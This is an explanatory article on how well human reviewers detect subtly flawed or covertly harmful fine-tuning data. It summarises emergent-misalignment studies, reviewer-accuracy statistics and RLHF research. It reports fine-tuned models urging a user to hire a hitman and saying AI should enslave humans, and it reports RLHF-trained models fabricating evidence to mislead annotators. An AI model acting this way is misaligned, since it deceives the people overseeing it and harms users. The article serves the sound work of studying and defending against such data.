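# How accurately human reviewers spot subtly wrong or covertly harmful training examples

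## Training data that misaligns a model and how visible its faults are

Human reviewers of training data read the examples a language model will learn from and flag the wrong or harmful ones before training starts. A language model, which is a program that produces text, acquires most of its abilities in a first round of training on far more text than any group of people could read. People can realistically review the data for fine-tuning, a later stage in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example usually pairs a user's request with the answer the model should learn to give, and a dataset may hold a few thousand such pairs.

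A model trained on poor code can be expected to write poor code. Since 2025, researchers have found that fine-tuning on examples with one narrow fault may also lead a model to give malicious answers on subjects the examples never touched. They call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against the intentions or interests of the people it should serve. A fault that a reviewer misses can therefore cause more than one wrong answer, so it matters how many such faults a careful reader would find.

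### The insecure-code experiment

The finding comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with some code without mentioning security, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security vulnerability. The reply includes no comment or warning.

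One of the requests is for a function that copies a file. The function in the reply copies the file, then sets the copy's permissions to 0o777, which lets every account on the machine read, change and run it. Readers who know Unix permissions will quickly see the problem, but others will miss it because the function is short and works.

After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out coding tasks, roughly as expected. The researchers then asked it open questions unrelated to code and had another language model score the answers for harm. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman, and when asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. With the later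 GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%.

To find what in the data caused the misalignment, Betley and colleagues trained models on three comparison datasets. One contained secure code, and another taught models to comply with harmful requests. The third kept the insecure code and changed only the request, so that the user asked for vulnerable code outright, for example to use in teaching. None of these models became misaligned in a similar way. The researchers hypothesize that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its messages. Secretly giving insecure code to someone who wanted working code looks malicious, while giving it to someone who requested it for a class does not.

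The same function can belong to a harmful dataset or a harmless one, depending on the sentence above it. A reviewer who checks only the code will therefore find the same vulnerabilities in both datasets and cannot tell them apart.

The well-known insecure-code result also does not generalize to all models. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), insecure code produces emergent misalignment within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families only in the variants built for coding. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly downloadable models on thirteen datasets. After training on insecure code, the models scored an average of 0.00 on the standard set of eight questions, although they gave more discriminatory answers. One recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed on any dataset, possibly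 because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

Giving no misaligned answers to the standard questions is weak evidence that a model is safe, though. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, misalignment rose in all their models fine-tuned on insecure code, including some that had seemed aligned before. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples. It gave almost no misaligned answers under standard testing, but it still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions when a coding instruction came first.

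### Three grades of visibility

Insecure code is one of many kinds of training data reported to cause emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues list 41 dataset files with such reports, on subjects from car maintenance to political opinions. The datasets differ greatly in how hard it is for a reviewer to find the fault in a row.

Some faults are obvious at a glance. In a dataset of bad advice on extreme sports, a user who asks which gear matters most for whitewater kayaking is told that a helmet and life jacket aren't strictly necessary. Almost anyone who reads that row will object to it, so a reviewer who approves it probably hasn't read it.

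Examples in the middle range have real faults that a competent reader could find with knowledge and time, but not at a glance. The file-copying function is one. Another is an answer about Lagrange multipliers, a method for finding the maximum or minimum of a function under a constraint, in which the assistant wrongly claims that the solution is always the global optimum. A mathematician would question the word "always", but most other people would take the notation as a sign that the writer knew the subject.

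Some data that misaligns a model has no fault in its content. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a "student" model trains on the output of a misaligned "teacher" model and picks up the misalignment although the data seems benign. Other datasets consist of statements of unusual aesthetic taste, each innocuous. Expertise does not help reviewers with rows like these, because they contain no error to find. A developer would need another protection, such as knowing which model wrote the data.

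A dataset of number sequences is a borderline case in this last group. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue sequences under a hidden instruction to be "evil and misaligned", deleted the instruction, and fine-tuned models on the 14,927 sequences that remained. The resulting models gave misaligned answers, especially when the question had the same format as the training data. Numbers such as 666 and 911 are common in these sequences. Someone who counted them across the whole file might become suspicious, but a reviewer who judges one row at a time sees a list of numbers.

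The grades also depend on who is reading. A systems administrator would see the fault in the permissions line at a glance, and a pharmacist would immediately reject an answer about drug doses that a good programmer may not be able to tell is wrong. This complicates the one set of experiments that directly compares obvious with subtle faults.

### Obvious and subtle errors in advice

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, built matched datasets in eight domains: health, law, education, career development, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each domain, they used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 user questions, then prompted separately for correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers. The three versions of each dataset share the same questions, so any difference between models trained on them should come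 from the answers.

One user in the health data gets nosebleeds after sitting in a sauna. The correct answer suggests fluids, a saline spray, less heat and a visit to a professional if the bleeding keeps coming back. The obviously incorrect answer recommends more time in the sauna so that the body gets used to it. The subtly incorrect answer recommends a daily low-dose aspirin before the sauna, with the explanation that aspirin thins the blood and so keeps the vessels from bursting. Aspirin does thin the blood, but this tends to make a nosebleed worse.

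Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on each dataset in three separate runs and tested the resulting models on 44 prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, a stricter standard than in the original experiment. The model stayed aligned after training on correct advice, but every dataset of incorrect advice misaligned it more than insecure code did. On average, subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

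That last difference is small and may be partly due to the scoring. The researchers replaced satirical or absurd answers with new samples because they wanted to count only real malice. Models trained on obvious errors produced more absurd answers, so this rule removed more of their output. The safer reading is that subtle errors did about as much harm as obvious ones, which is a problem for anyone who relies on review to catch them.

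Wang and colleagues call the answers "subtle" based on the prompt that generated them and on "qualitative inspection", in which they found the obvious answers often cartoonishly wrong and the subtle ones more technical and less conspicuous. They did not test how many faults reviewers would miss in each set.

The published examples suggest that the labels "obvious" and "subtle" don't always match how easy the errors are to spot. One user in Virginia asks whether the police can get the results of a consumer ancestry test. The "obvious" answer says the police have unrestricted access to every ancestry database, which a worried layperson could easily believe. The "subtle" answer says they cannot obtain the data even with a search warrant, which any lawyer would question. For a car owner with flickering dashboard lights, both answers amount to "keep driving". The subtle one adds a false explanation,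 that condensation has formed on the gauges, but the obvious one isn't absurd either. Many of the subtle answers and some of the obvious ones probably belong in the middle range for a reader without the relevant training, though these data are not enough to estimate how many.

Other work suggests instead that worse errors do more damage. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) graded wrongness in finer steps. They generated wrong answers to arithmetic word problems and to questions about trivia, cooking and sports rules. They then had a model rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong, and had another model rate how wrong every answer was from 1 to 10. In mathematics, a 3 or 4 meant a single wrong step, and a 9 or 10 meant nonsense. They sorted the answers into five groups by rating and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each group. For mathematics,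 the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. Domingues and colleagues assumed something similar when they chose the most overt version of each dataset as the most likely to misalign a model.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues varied how wrong the answers were, whereas Wang and colleagues asked for errors that are hard to notice, and an answer can be both. A slip in a long calculation and advice to take aspirin for a nosebleed can both get past a reviewer, but the slip is a mild error and the advice is a serious one. If the degree of wrongness drives the effect, a review that misses only slips may let through fairly little misalignment, while one that misses confident, plausible, dangerous advice lets through a good deal. This explanation is a conjecture, because the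 studies also differ in model and subject matter.

### Spotting a fault and foreseeing its effect

These results matter for what reviewers are asked to decide. Judging whether an example is wrong is a different task from judging whether training on it would misalign a model, and a person can be excellent at one and very poor at the other. Training on the number sequences causes misalignment even though they contain no errors, and training on the insecure code written for a class causes none despite its many security holes.

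Even plainly bad rows differ in how much they misalign a model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each row in three of Wang and colleagues' advice datasets pushes a model towards misaligned answers. Their method compares how a row changes the model's internal settings during training with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. To check the estimates, they removed rows and trained again. A model trained on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the rows barely changed that rate. Removing the fifth with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%.

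The researchers also tested WildGuard, an automatic classifier for harmful text, on an even mix of good and bad advice. It separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. This means it would rank a random bad answer as more harmful than a random good one 9,998 times in 10,000. The influence estimates scored 0.9171 on the same task. But WildGuard's higher AUC gave it no advantage when the researchers used the scores to choose which rows to remove. On the dataset of purely bad career advice, removing the rows it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

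Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the rows for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety and other qualities. Influential rows tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. Which rows were influential also depended on the model, so a reviewer cannot identify them from the text alone. On the career and education data, the rankings from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas repeated runs of the same model agreed at 0.75 to 0.85.

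Villegas-Suarez and colleagues reached the same conclusion using single false facts. They took twelve recent events whose true outcome the model already favoured, and wrote two datasets asserting the same false outcome for each. For one, they had a model assert the falsehood without ever admitting it was false. For the other, they described a coherent world in which it was true. The second version misaligned the model less for eleven of the twelve facts, apparently because the model came closer to believing the falsehood. A fact-checker could correctly mark both versions as false and still not know which was more dangerous.

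These false facts also show why reviewers' instructions matter. Llama Guard, another automatic safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of the rows in any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge checking for harm flagged at most 1.2%. Both caught between 76% and 99% of overtly harmful medical and financial advice. They were designed to detect harmful content, and a false statement about a recent event contains none. A person told to look only for harm might well pass the same rows, but an instruction to look for errors would at least give them a reason to check.

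A suitable expert can usually tell whether an example is wrong, and studies of human reviewers mostly score people on this. Separate research tries to predict what training will do. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), for instance, has language models read a whole dataset and report the patterns that might misalign a model. A reviewer can be useful without making that prediction. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models trained on correct answers stayed aligned, so for that kind of data it is enough to find the wrong answers, provided that the share of bad examples left behind is small.

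## Measuring how often a reviewer finds a bad example

To predict how many bad examples a review will leave in the data, a developer needs to know how often the reviewer flags bad examples and how often the same reviewer flags good ones. A single figure such as "90% accurate" gives neither rate, as a made-up dataset of 10,000 examples shows.

### Catch rate, false alarms and precision

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 rows are bad, which is a prevalence of 2%. A reviewer flags 140 of the 200, which is a catch rate of 70% (many papers call it recall or sensitivity). The reviewer also flags 980 of the 9,800 good rows, which is a false-alarm rate of 10%.

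| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rows | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Good rows | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| All rows | 1,120 | 8,880 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged rows that are really bad. Here it is 140 out of 1,120, or 12.5%, so seven of every eight flags are false alarms. This is mostly due to the dataset rather than poor reviewing. Good rows outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate on the good rows produces many false alarms. If the reviewer kept the same two rates on a dataset where half the rows were bad, precision would be 87.5%.

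A reviewer's precision on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to their precision on another. The catch rate and false-alarm rate vary less between datasets, but they still vary, because people tend to miss more faults when faults are rare. Overall accuracy is the least useful measure, because this reviewer is right on 89.6% of the rows but would be right on 98% by flagging nothing.

Which mistakes matter depends on what the developer does with the flags. If the developer deletes every flagged example, this removes 980 good examples and leaves 60 bad ones, so the prevalence falls from 2% to about 0.7%. If the developer only wants to decide whether to reject the whole dataset, an expert could recheck 40 of the flagged examples and expect to find about five bad ones, which may be enough to decide.

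### Ability and willingness to flag

A reviewer can raise the catch rate by flagging more rows, without getting better at reviewing. Flagging every row would give a catch rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that each row gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, that bad rows tend to give a stronger impression than good ones, and that the reviewer flags a row when the impression passes a personal threshold. Ability is the distance between the typical impressions from good and bad rows. Willingness to flag is the position of the threshold. The measure of ability is called d' ("d-prime"):

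d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The reviewer in the table has a d' of about 1.8. A reviewer who flags good and bad rows equally often has a d' of 0.

A reviewer who catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 30% of the good rows also has a d' of about 1.8. This reviewer tells good rows from bad as well as the reviewer in the table does, but flags more readily. On the same 10,000 rows, they would miss 20 faults instead of 60 and raise 2,940 false alarms instead of 980. Someone who catches 70% of the faults but flags half of the good rows has a d' of about 0.5, yet would look as good as the reviewer in the table if judged by catch rate alone.

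If d' is high and the catch rate is low, the developer can ask the reviewer to flag more freely. If d' is low, that request will mostly produce false alarms, and the developer needs a more knowledgeable reviewer or has to allow more time. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the impressions from good and bad rows follow bell curves of equal width. It also fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add half a row to each of the four inner cells of the table.

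Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, give an extreme case of a misleading catch rate. They asked 15 language models, most of them small or medium-sized, whether clinical notes contained a medical error. Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, flagged 94.2% of the notes with errors, but it also flagged 92.8% of the correct notes, which puts its d' at about 0.1. On one test set it still ranked among the top three models by F1, a popular score that combines precision with catch rate. Catch rate and F1 would likewise overstate the skill of a human reviewer who flagged nearly everything.

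### Why agreement is not accuracy

All these measures need an answer key. Projects that lack one usually report how often their annotators agree. Agreement shows that people apply the instructions consistently, but two people can miss the same fault. Two programmers who don't know Unix permissions would both approve the file-copying function from the insecure-code dataset, and the project would count their agreement as evidence of good reviewing.

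When faults are rare, worse reviewers can agree with each other more often than better ones do. Two people who each flag 1% of rows at random will agree on 98% of the rows. Two people who each perform like the reviewer in the table, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on only about 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, barely separates the two pairs, at 0 for the random pair and about 0.07 for the competent one.

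Many published agreement rates come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had chosen them partly for their skill at spotting potentially harmful answers. A separate group that OpenAI hired without this screening agreed 77.3% of the time, so higher agreement doesn't reliably indicate more careful selection.

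Other preference-labelling projects report similar figures. Annotators for *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, agreed 67.0% of the time. For *RMB* (2024), a test of the models that score answers during RLHF, students agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful. These agreement rates don't measure how often reviewers catch bad examples. Two labelers may disagree because both answers are acceptable, or agree because both missed an error in the answer they preferred.

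Some projects treat agreement as a kind of accuracy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) assessed labelers by how often they preferred the same summary as the researchers did. On one subset of the data, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can raise agreement by spreading a mistake as well as by correcting one.

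Combining several reviewers' opinions can correct one person's mistake, but not a mistake they all make. In the same project, taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. *RMB* built a "golden set" from comparisons on which three annotators agreed unanimously, then scored AI judges against it. If all three annotators had missed an error, a judge that detected it would score lower.

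Agreement above chance is also weak evidence that reviewers are accurate. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose one of four labels, and all three matched on 39.18% of the samples. Uniform guessing would produce 6.25%, and the researchers conclude that consistency was high. The comparison rules out guessing, but annotators who shared the same wrong idea would also agree far more often than chance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) raises a related worry about using the same labelers to train and evaluate a model. Good ratings would show that the model had learned to please those labelers, but not that their ratings captured what the researchers cared about.

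### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A developer can put known faults into some training examples and count how many the reviewer finds. OpenAI has tested paid annotators this way with bugs inserted into code.

Matched pairs make the best test material. The developer starts with rows that an expert has confirmed as correct and writes a copy of each that differs only in the fault. For example, the correct answer to the nosebleed question might recommend a saline spray, and the copy a daily aspirin, with the same length, tone and layout. If the faulty rows were also clumsier or longer, a reviewer could score well by noticing those differences without finding the fault.

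Zhang and Beheshti used pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence and counted how often a model both flagged the faulty note and passed the correct one. Flipping a coin for each note would get both right 25% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse on average, mainly because they tended to give both notes the same verdict. Zhang and Beheshti also show that this both-correct rate cannot exceed the lower of the catch rate and the share of good notes passed. For the reviewer in the table, the maximum is 70%, and the expected rate is 63% if the two verdicts are independent.

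The models never saw the two notes side by side, and human reviewers shouldn't either, because comparing them would reveal the fault. People also remember what they have read, so the developer should place the two versions far apart in the queue or give them to different reviewers. With different reviewers, the developer can't calculate a both-correct rate for one person but can still calculate the catch rate and false-alarm rate.

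The developer then mixes the test rows into ordinary work. Reviewers may know that checks take place, but not which rows are checks. Planted faults should be few compared with the whole dataset, or the test will make faults more common than they are in real work. Adding 50 to the example dataset would raise the prevalence of faults only from 2% to about 2.5%. Such checks needn't be a large burden. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, about 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool that the researchers used for calibration. The developer must remove the planted faults before training.

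The planted faults have to be as hard to spot as the faults that worry the developer. Many projects use easy checks, which only test whether someone is paying attention. *HREF*, for example, admitted annotators who got at least nine out of ten easily distinguishable pairs right. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had 124 crowd workers compare short hotel blurbs written by a language model with the full hotel descriptions. Each worker received eight ordinary items and two planted checks. Only 24% of the workers passed, even though one check described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River.

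False alarms were a large part of the problem in that study. Experts at the hotel-search company trivago examined 60 of the passages that workers had marked as errors, and 32 contained no error. A test with only faulty rows would not have revealed this, and a worker who flagged everything would have scored perfectly on it. Measuring a reviewer's accuracy therefore requires their verdicts on the correct versions as much as on the faulty ones.

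A small test gives only a rough answer, so the result needs an interval. Suppose that a reviewer finds 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, runs from about 56% to 81% at the 95% level. For an observed share p in n rows, its two ends are:

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

With 140 found out of 200, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%. With only two checks, as in the hotel study, a perfect score is compatible with a catch rate as low as 34%. The false-alarm rate needs an interval too. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5 of 50 correct rows, the rate is 10% and the interval runs from about 4% to 21%. Across 9,800 good rows, that means roughly 430 to 2,100 false alarms.

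The planted-error score also gives an estimate of how many real faults the data holds. If the reviewer found 35 of 50 planted errors and 140 real ones, those 140 are probably about 70% of the real total, which would be 200. Using the ends of the Wilson interval gives a range of roughly 170 to 250. The calculation is valid only if real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Harlan Mills proposed this method for software testing in 1972, and later critics argued that planted bugs are much easier to find than accidental ones. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues recount that history in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001). If the critics are right, the planted-error score is too high, which makes the estimated total too low.

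One remedy is to plant old mistakes. In the experiments that Briand and colleagues analysed, the experimenters reinserted faults into the test documents that developers had really made or that had been found in later stages of development. A developer who reviews training data could likewise reuse errors from earlier batches.

Whether planted errors are a fair test also depends on what the review is meant to catch. Many of the datasets that produce emergent misalignment contain wrong answers that a language model wrote on request, and errors planted in the same way are a fair test of whether reviewers would catch that kind of data. They are a weaker guide to whether reviewers would catch the accidental errors of a tired human writer, which may run through a whole answer instead of appearing in one sentence.

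### Estimating misses without an answer key

Two independent reviewers' findings can be compared to estimate the total number of errors, even if none were planted. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. Researchers trap some animals, mark them, release them and set the traps again. If many of the animals in the second catch are marked, the population is probably small.

In a review, the faults that both people find take the place of the marked animals. Suppose that reviewer A flags 40 real faults and reviewer B flags 30, and that 12 are on both lists. B has found 12 of A's 40, or 30%. If B is just as good at finding the faults that A missed, then B's 30 faults are about 30% of all the faults, and the dataset contains about 100. Together the two found 58, so about 42 remain. As a formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

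total faults = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The same figures give each person's catch rate, 40% for A and 30% for B. The faults are spread over thousands of separate rows, but the counts can be added up, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out for inspected items in general.

Someone must first check that the flags are real, because a false alarm that only one person raised adds to that person's total but not to the overlap. If each list in the example contained 20 extra false alarms, none of them shared, the formula would give 60 × 50 / 12, or 250 faults. Small overlaps also make the estimate unstable, and with no overlap the formula divides by zero. A version by the statistician Chapman adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives about 97 in this example and produces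 an answer even when there is no overlap.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Suppose the dataset also contains 60 faults that neither reviewer has the knowledge to see. A still finds 40, B still finds 30 and the overlap is still 12, so the estimate remains 100 although the true number is 160. The estimate will also be too low if some faults are just harder to find than others, because both reviewers will mostly find the easy ones. Their lists will then overlap heavily, which makes it look as if few faults are left.

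El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured this error by simulating reviews of a document with 30 faults. In one set of simulations, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding each easy fault and an 8% chance of finding each hard one. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate was typically about 3% too low when all the faults were easy, 30% too low when a third were hard, and 57% too low (about 13 faults instead of 30) when two thirds were hard. Data in the middle range probably resemble the mixed cases, since some rows will be easy for a given reviewer and others nearly impossible.

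Tests on real inspectors show the same bias. Briand and colleagues took results from software professionals at NASA who had each searched requirements documents for 15 to 29 known faults, grouped them into teams of two to six, and compared several estimators with the true totals. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met their standard, which allowed a typical error of 20% and no extreme outliers. They recommend at least four inspectors and the jackknife estimator, which allows some faults to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates and propose a correction based on past experience.

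The estimated total can instead be too high if the reviewers look for different things, because their lists will hardly overlap. This can happen if one person checks code for security holes and another checks it for bad arithmetic. If they discuss rows while they work, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The reviewers should therefore work separately on the same rows, with the same instructions.

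Software inspection, in which people read code or design documents to find faults before testing, has used capture-recapture since 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). It is usually used to decide whether to inspect a document again. El-Emam and Laitenberger used 57% as one possible passing mark, which is the average share of faults that inspections found in a literature review they cite. Suppose a document has 30 faults, but the formula estimates 24. If inspectors have found 20, the document passes with either total. If they have found only 15, the estimated share is 63% instead of the true 50%, so the document passes when it should have failed.

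Most of these evaluations used documents with a known number of faults. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argue that the method also needs testing on naturally occurring faults, and they used requirements documents from a student software project. For training data, a capture-recapture estimate is best treated as a minimum, provided that the reviewers worked independently and looked for the same things. If the estimate based on two programmers' lists is 100 faults in a medical dataset, a pharmacist may well find more. The developer can check by planting a few drug-dose errors and seeing whether either programmer flags them.

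## What paid annotators miss in wrong AI answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. They counted how often paid annotators approved wrong answers from the model before and after RLHF. Because the researchers knew which answers were wrong, the counts also show how often the annotators caught the errors.

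### Wrong answers that readers and programmers approved

The researchers hired 35 people for a reading task through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each item had a passage of nearly 4,000 words, a question about it and two possible answers. A model had picked one answer and written an argument for it. The annotator had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

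For a programming task, the researchers hired ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Each student had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a given problem, and could write tests and run the code. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average.

Annotators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. On programs, they earned $9 for a fully confident correct verdict and $1 for a fully confident wrong one. They rated their confidence that the model was right on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

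RLHF needs a reward, a score that stands in for human approval during training. For the reading task, the researchers tried two rewards, one from a model trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and one from a model trained on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that annotators relied on a few simple tests of their own. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that annotators approved, and the catch rate is 100% minus that figure.

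| Task and reward | Approved before RLHF | Approved after RLHF | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The two reading rows start from different figures because the researchers compared only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and that set differs between the two rewards.

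The reading task had two options, so a reader guessing at random would approve half of the wrong answers. Before RLHF, the readers did only a little better than that. Afterwards they did much worse, which suggests that the model's arguments were misleading them. Readers misjudged 42.9% of all answers, right and wrong, before training with the first reward and 58.5% after it. For programs, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

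The models hardly became more accurate, but annotators approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The programming result is less surprising, since the reward was built to imitate the annotators' habits. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss because developers commonly use that kind of data.

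Neither column of catch rates applies directly to the datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Nobody optimized the wrong advice in those datasets to win approval, so the rates before RLHF are the closer comparison. But GPT-4o wrote much of that advice, and it writes more fluently than the small 2023 models in this experiment, which had about 7 billion parameters.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

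The annotators explained their verdicts, and the researchers read these explanations alongside the answers. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and their reasoning errors were harder to see. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, which could mislead even an annotator who went back to check the passage.

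One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The model chose the wrong option, that publishers would have more money, and supported it with invented quotations full of economic statistics. An annotator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Even if the statistics had been genuine, they wouldn't have shown that publishers gained, because they were about the British and Australian economies.

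When checking programs, annotators often looked first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. After RLHF, the model made fewer of these mistakes, and its wrong programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer small, separate functions. Annotators who couldn't follow the code relied on the three to five tests they wrote themselves, and a wrong program could pass all of them. In one case, a program passed every test the annotator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to locate.

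An older experiment isolates the effect of tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative when writing summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Crowdworkers then marked whether each text contained factual errors, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

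Among texts written with no instruction about tone, the crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of them and the researchers in 20.3%. The crowdworkers therefore caught at most about 21% of the faulty texts, even if all their flags were correct. For authoritative texts, the crowdworkers reported errors in 2.2% and the researchers in 24.6%, so the crowdworkers caught at most about 9%. For cautious texts, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%, and the maximum was about 57%.

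These ceilings are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 texts in each tone and knew what they hoped to find. The 95% interval around their 20.3% estimate runs from about 12% to 32%. But even if the true rate was 12%, the crowdworkers caught little more than a third of the faulty texts.

Crowdworkers also missed errors that needed no outside knowledge. Hosking and colleagues asked annotators whether each text misrepresented information in the user's request, which they could check by comparing the two. In authoritative texts, crowdworkers reported such errors 2.6% of the time and the researchers reported them 19.3% of the time. Complex vocabulary had no comparable effect, because crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in difficult prose as in simple prose.

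In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the training rows that did most to misalign a model tended to sound overconfident. Because of that tone, untrained reviewers may be worst at catching some of the most harmful rows.

### Bugs that experienced contractors missed

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested contractors from the pool that labelled training data for ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Their task was to review short pieces of code written by ChatGPT and point out any problems. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

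Other contractors had planted the bugs by editing ChatGPT's code to add a subtle fault, then explaining it as if they had found it during a review. They were also asked to check that an AI reviewer missed the fault in at least one of three attempts. For example, one correct function returned `n` separate empty lists. The altered version, `[[]] * n`, repeated the same list `n` times, so anything added to one appeared in all of them. The two results look the same when printed until someone adds an item.

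The researchers compared the contractors with ChatGPT and with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that they had trained to criticise code. Another contractor, who had a description of the planted bug, judged whether each review had pointed it out. Both models caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. The paper shows the catch rates only as bars without printed values, so it gives no exact figure to use in an estimate.

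McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the contractors' shortfall to three causes, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments than the models, they sometimes didn't know the relevant Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

The first cause partly reflects how willing reviewers are to flag problems. The researchers found that reviews with more comments were more likely to catch the planted bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and problems that didn't exist. The contractors raised far fewer false problems than the models, so their low catch rate overstates how much worse they were than the models at telling good code from bad.

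The planted bugs were also harder to find than the errors in another of the researchers' test sets, which were real ChatGPT mistakes. But those mistakes came from answers that an earlier annotator had already marked down for a clear fault. Because that set leaves out the errors people miss, it makes reviewers look better than they are. Reviewers probably catch ordinary model errors more often than they catch the planted bugs, but less often than they catch the errors in that set.

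The researchers also gave some contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft of their review. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. Contractors who used CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone and raised fewer false problems than CriticGPT did by itself. Other contractors preferred these assisted reviews to unaided ones about 60% of the time.

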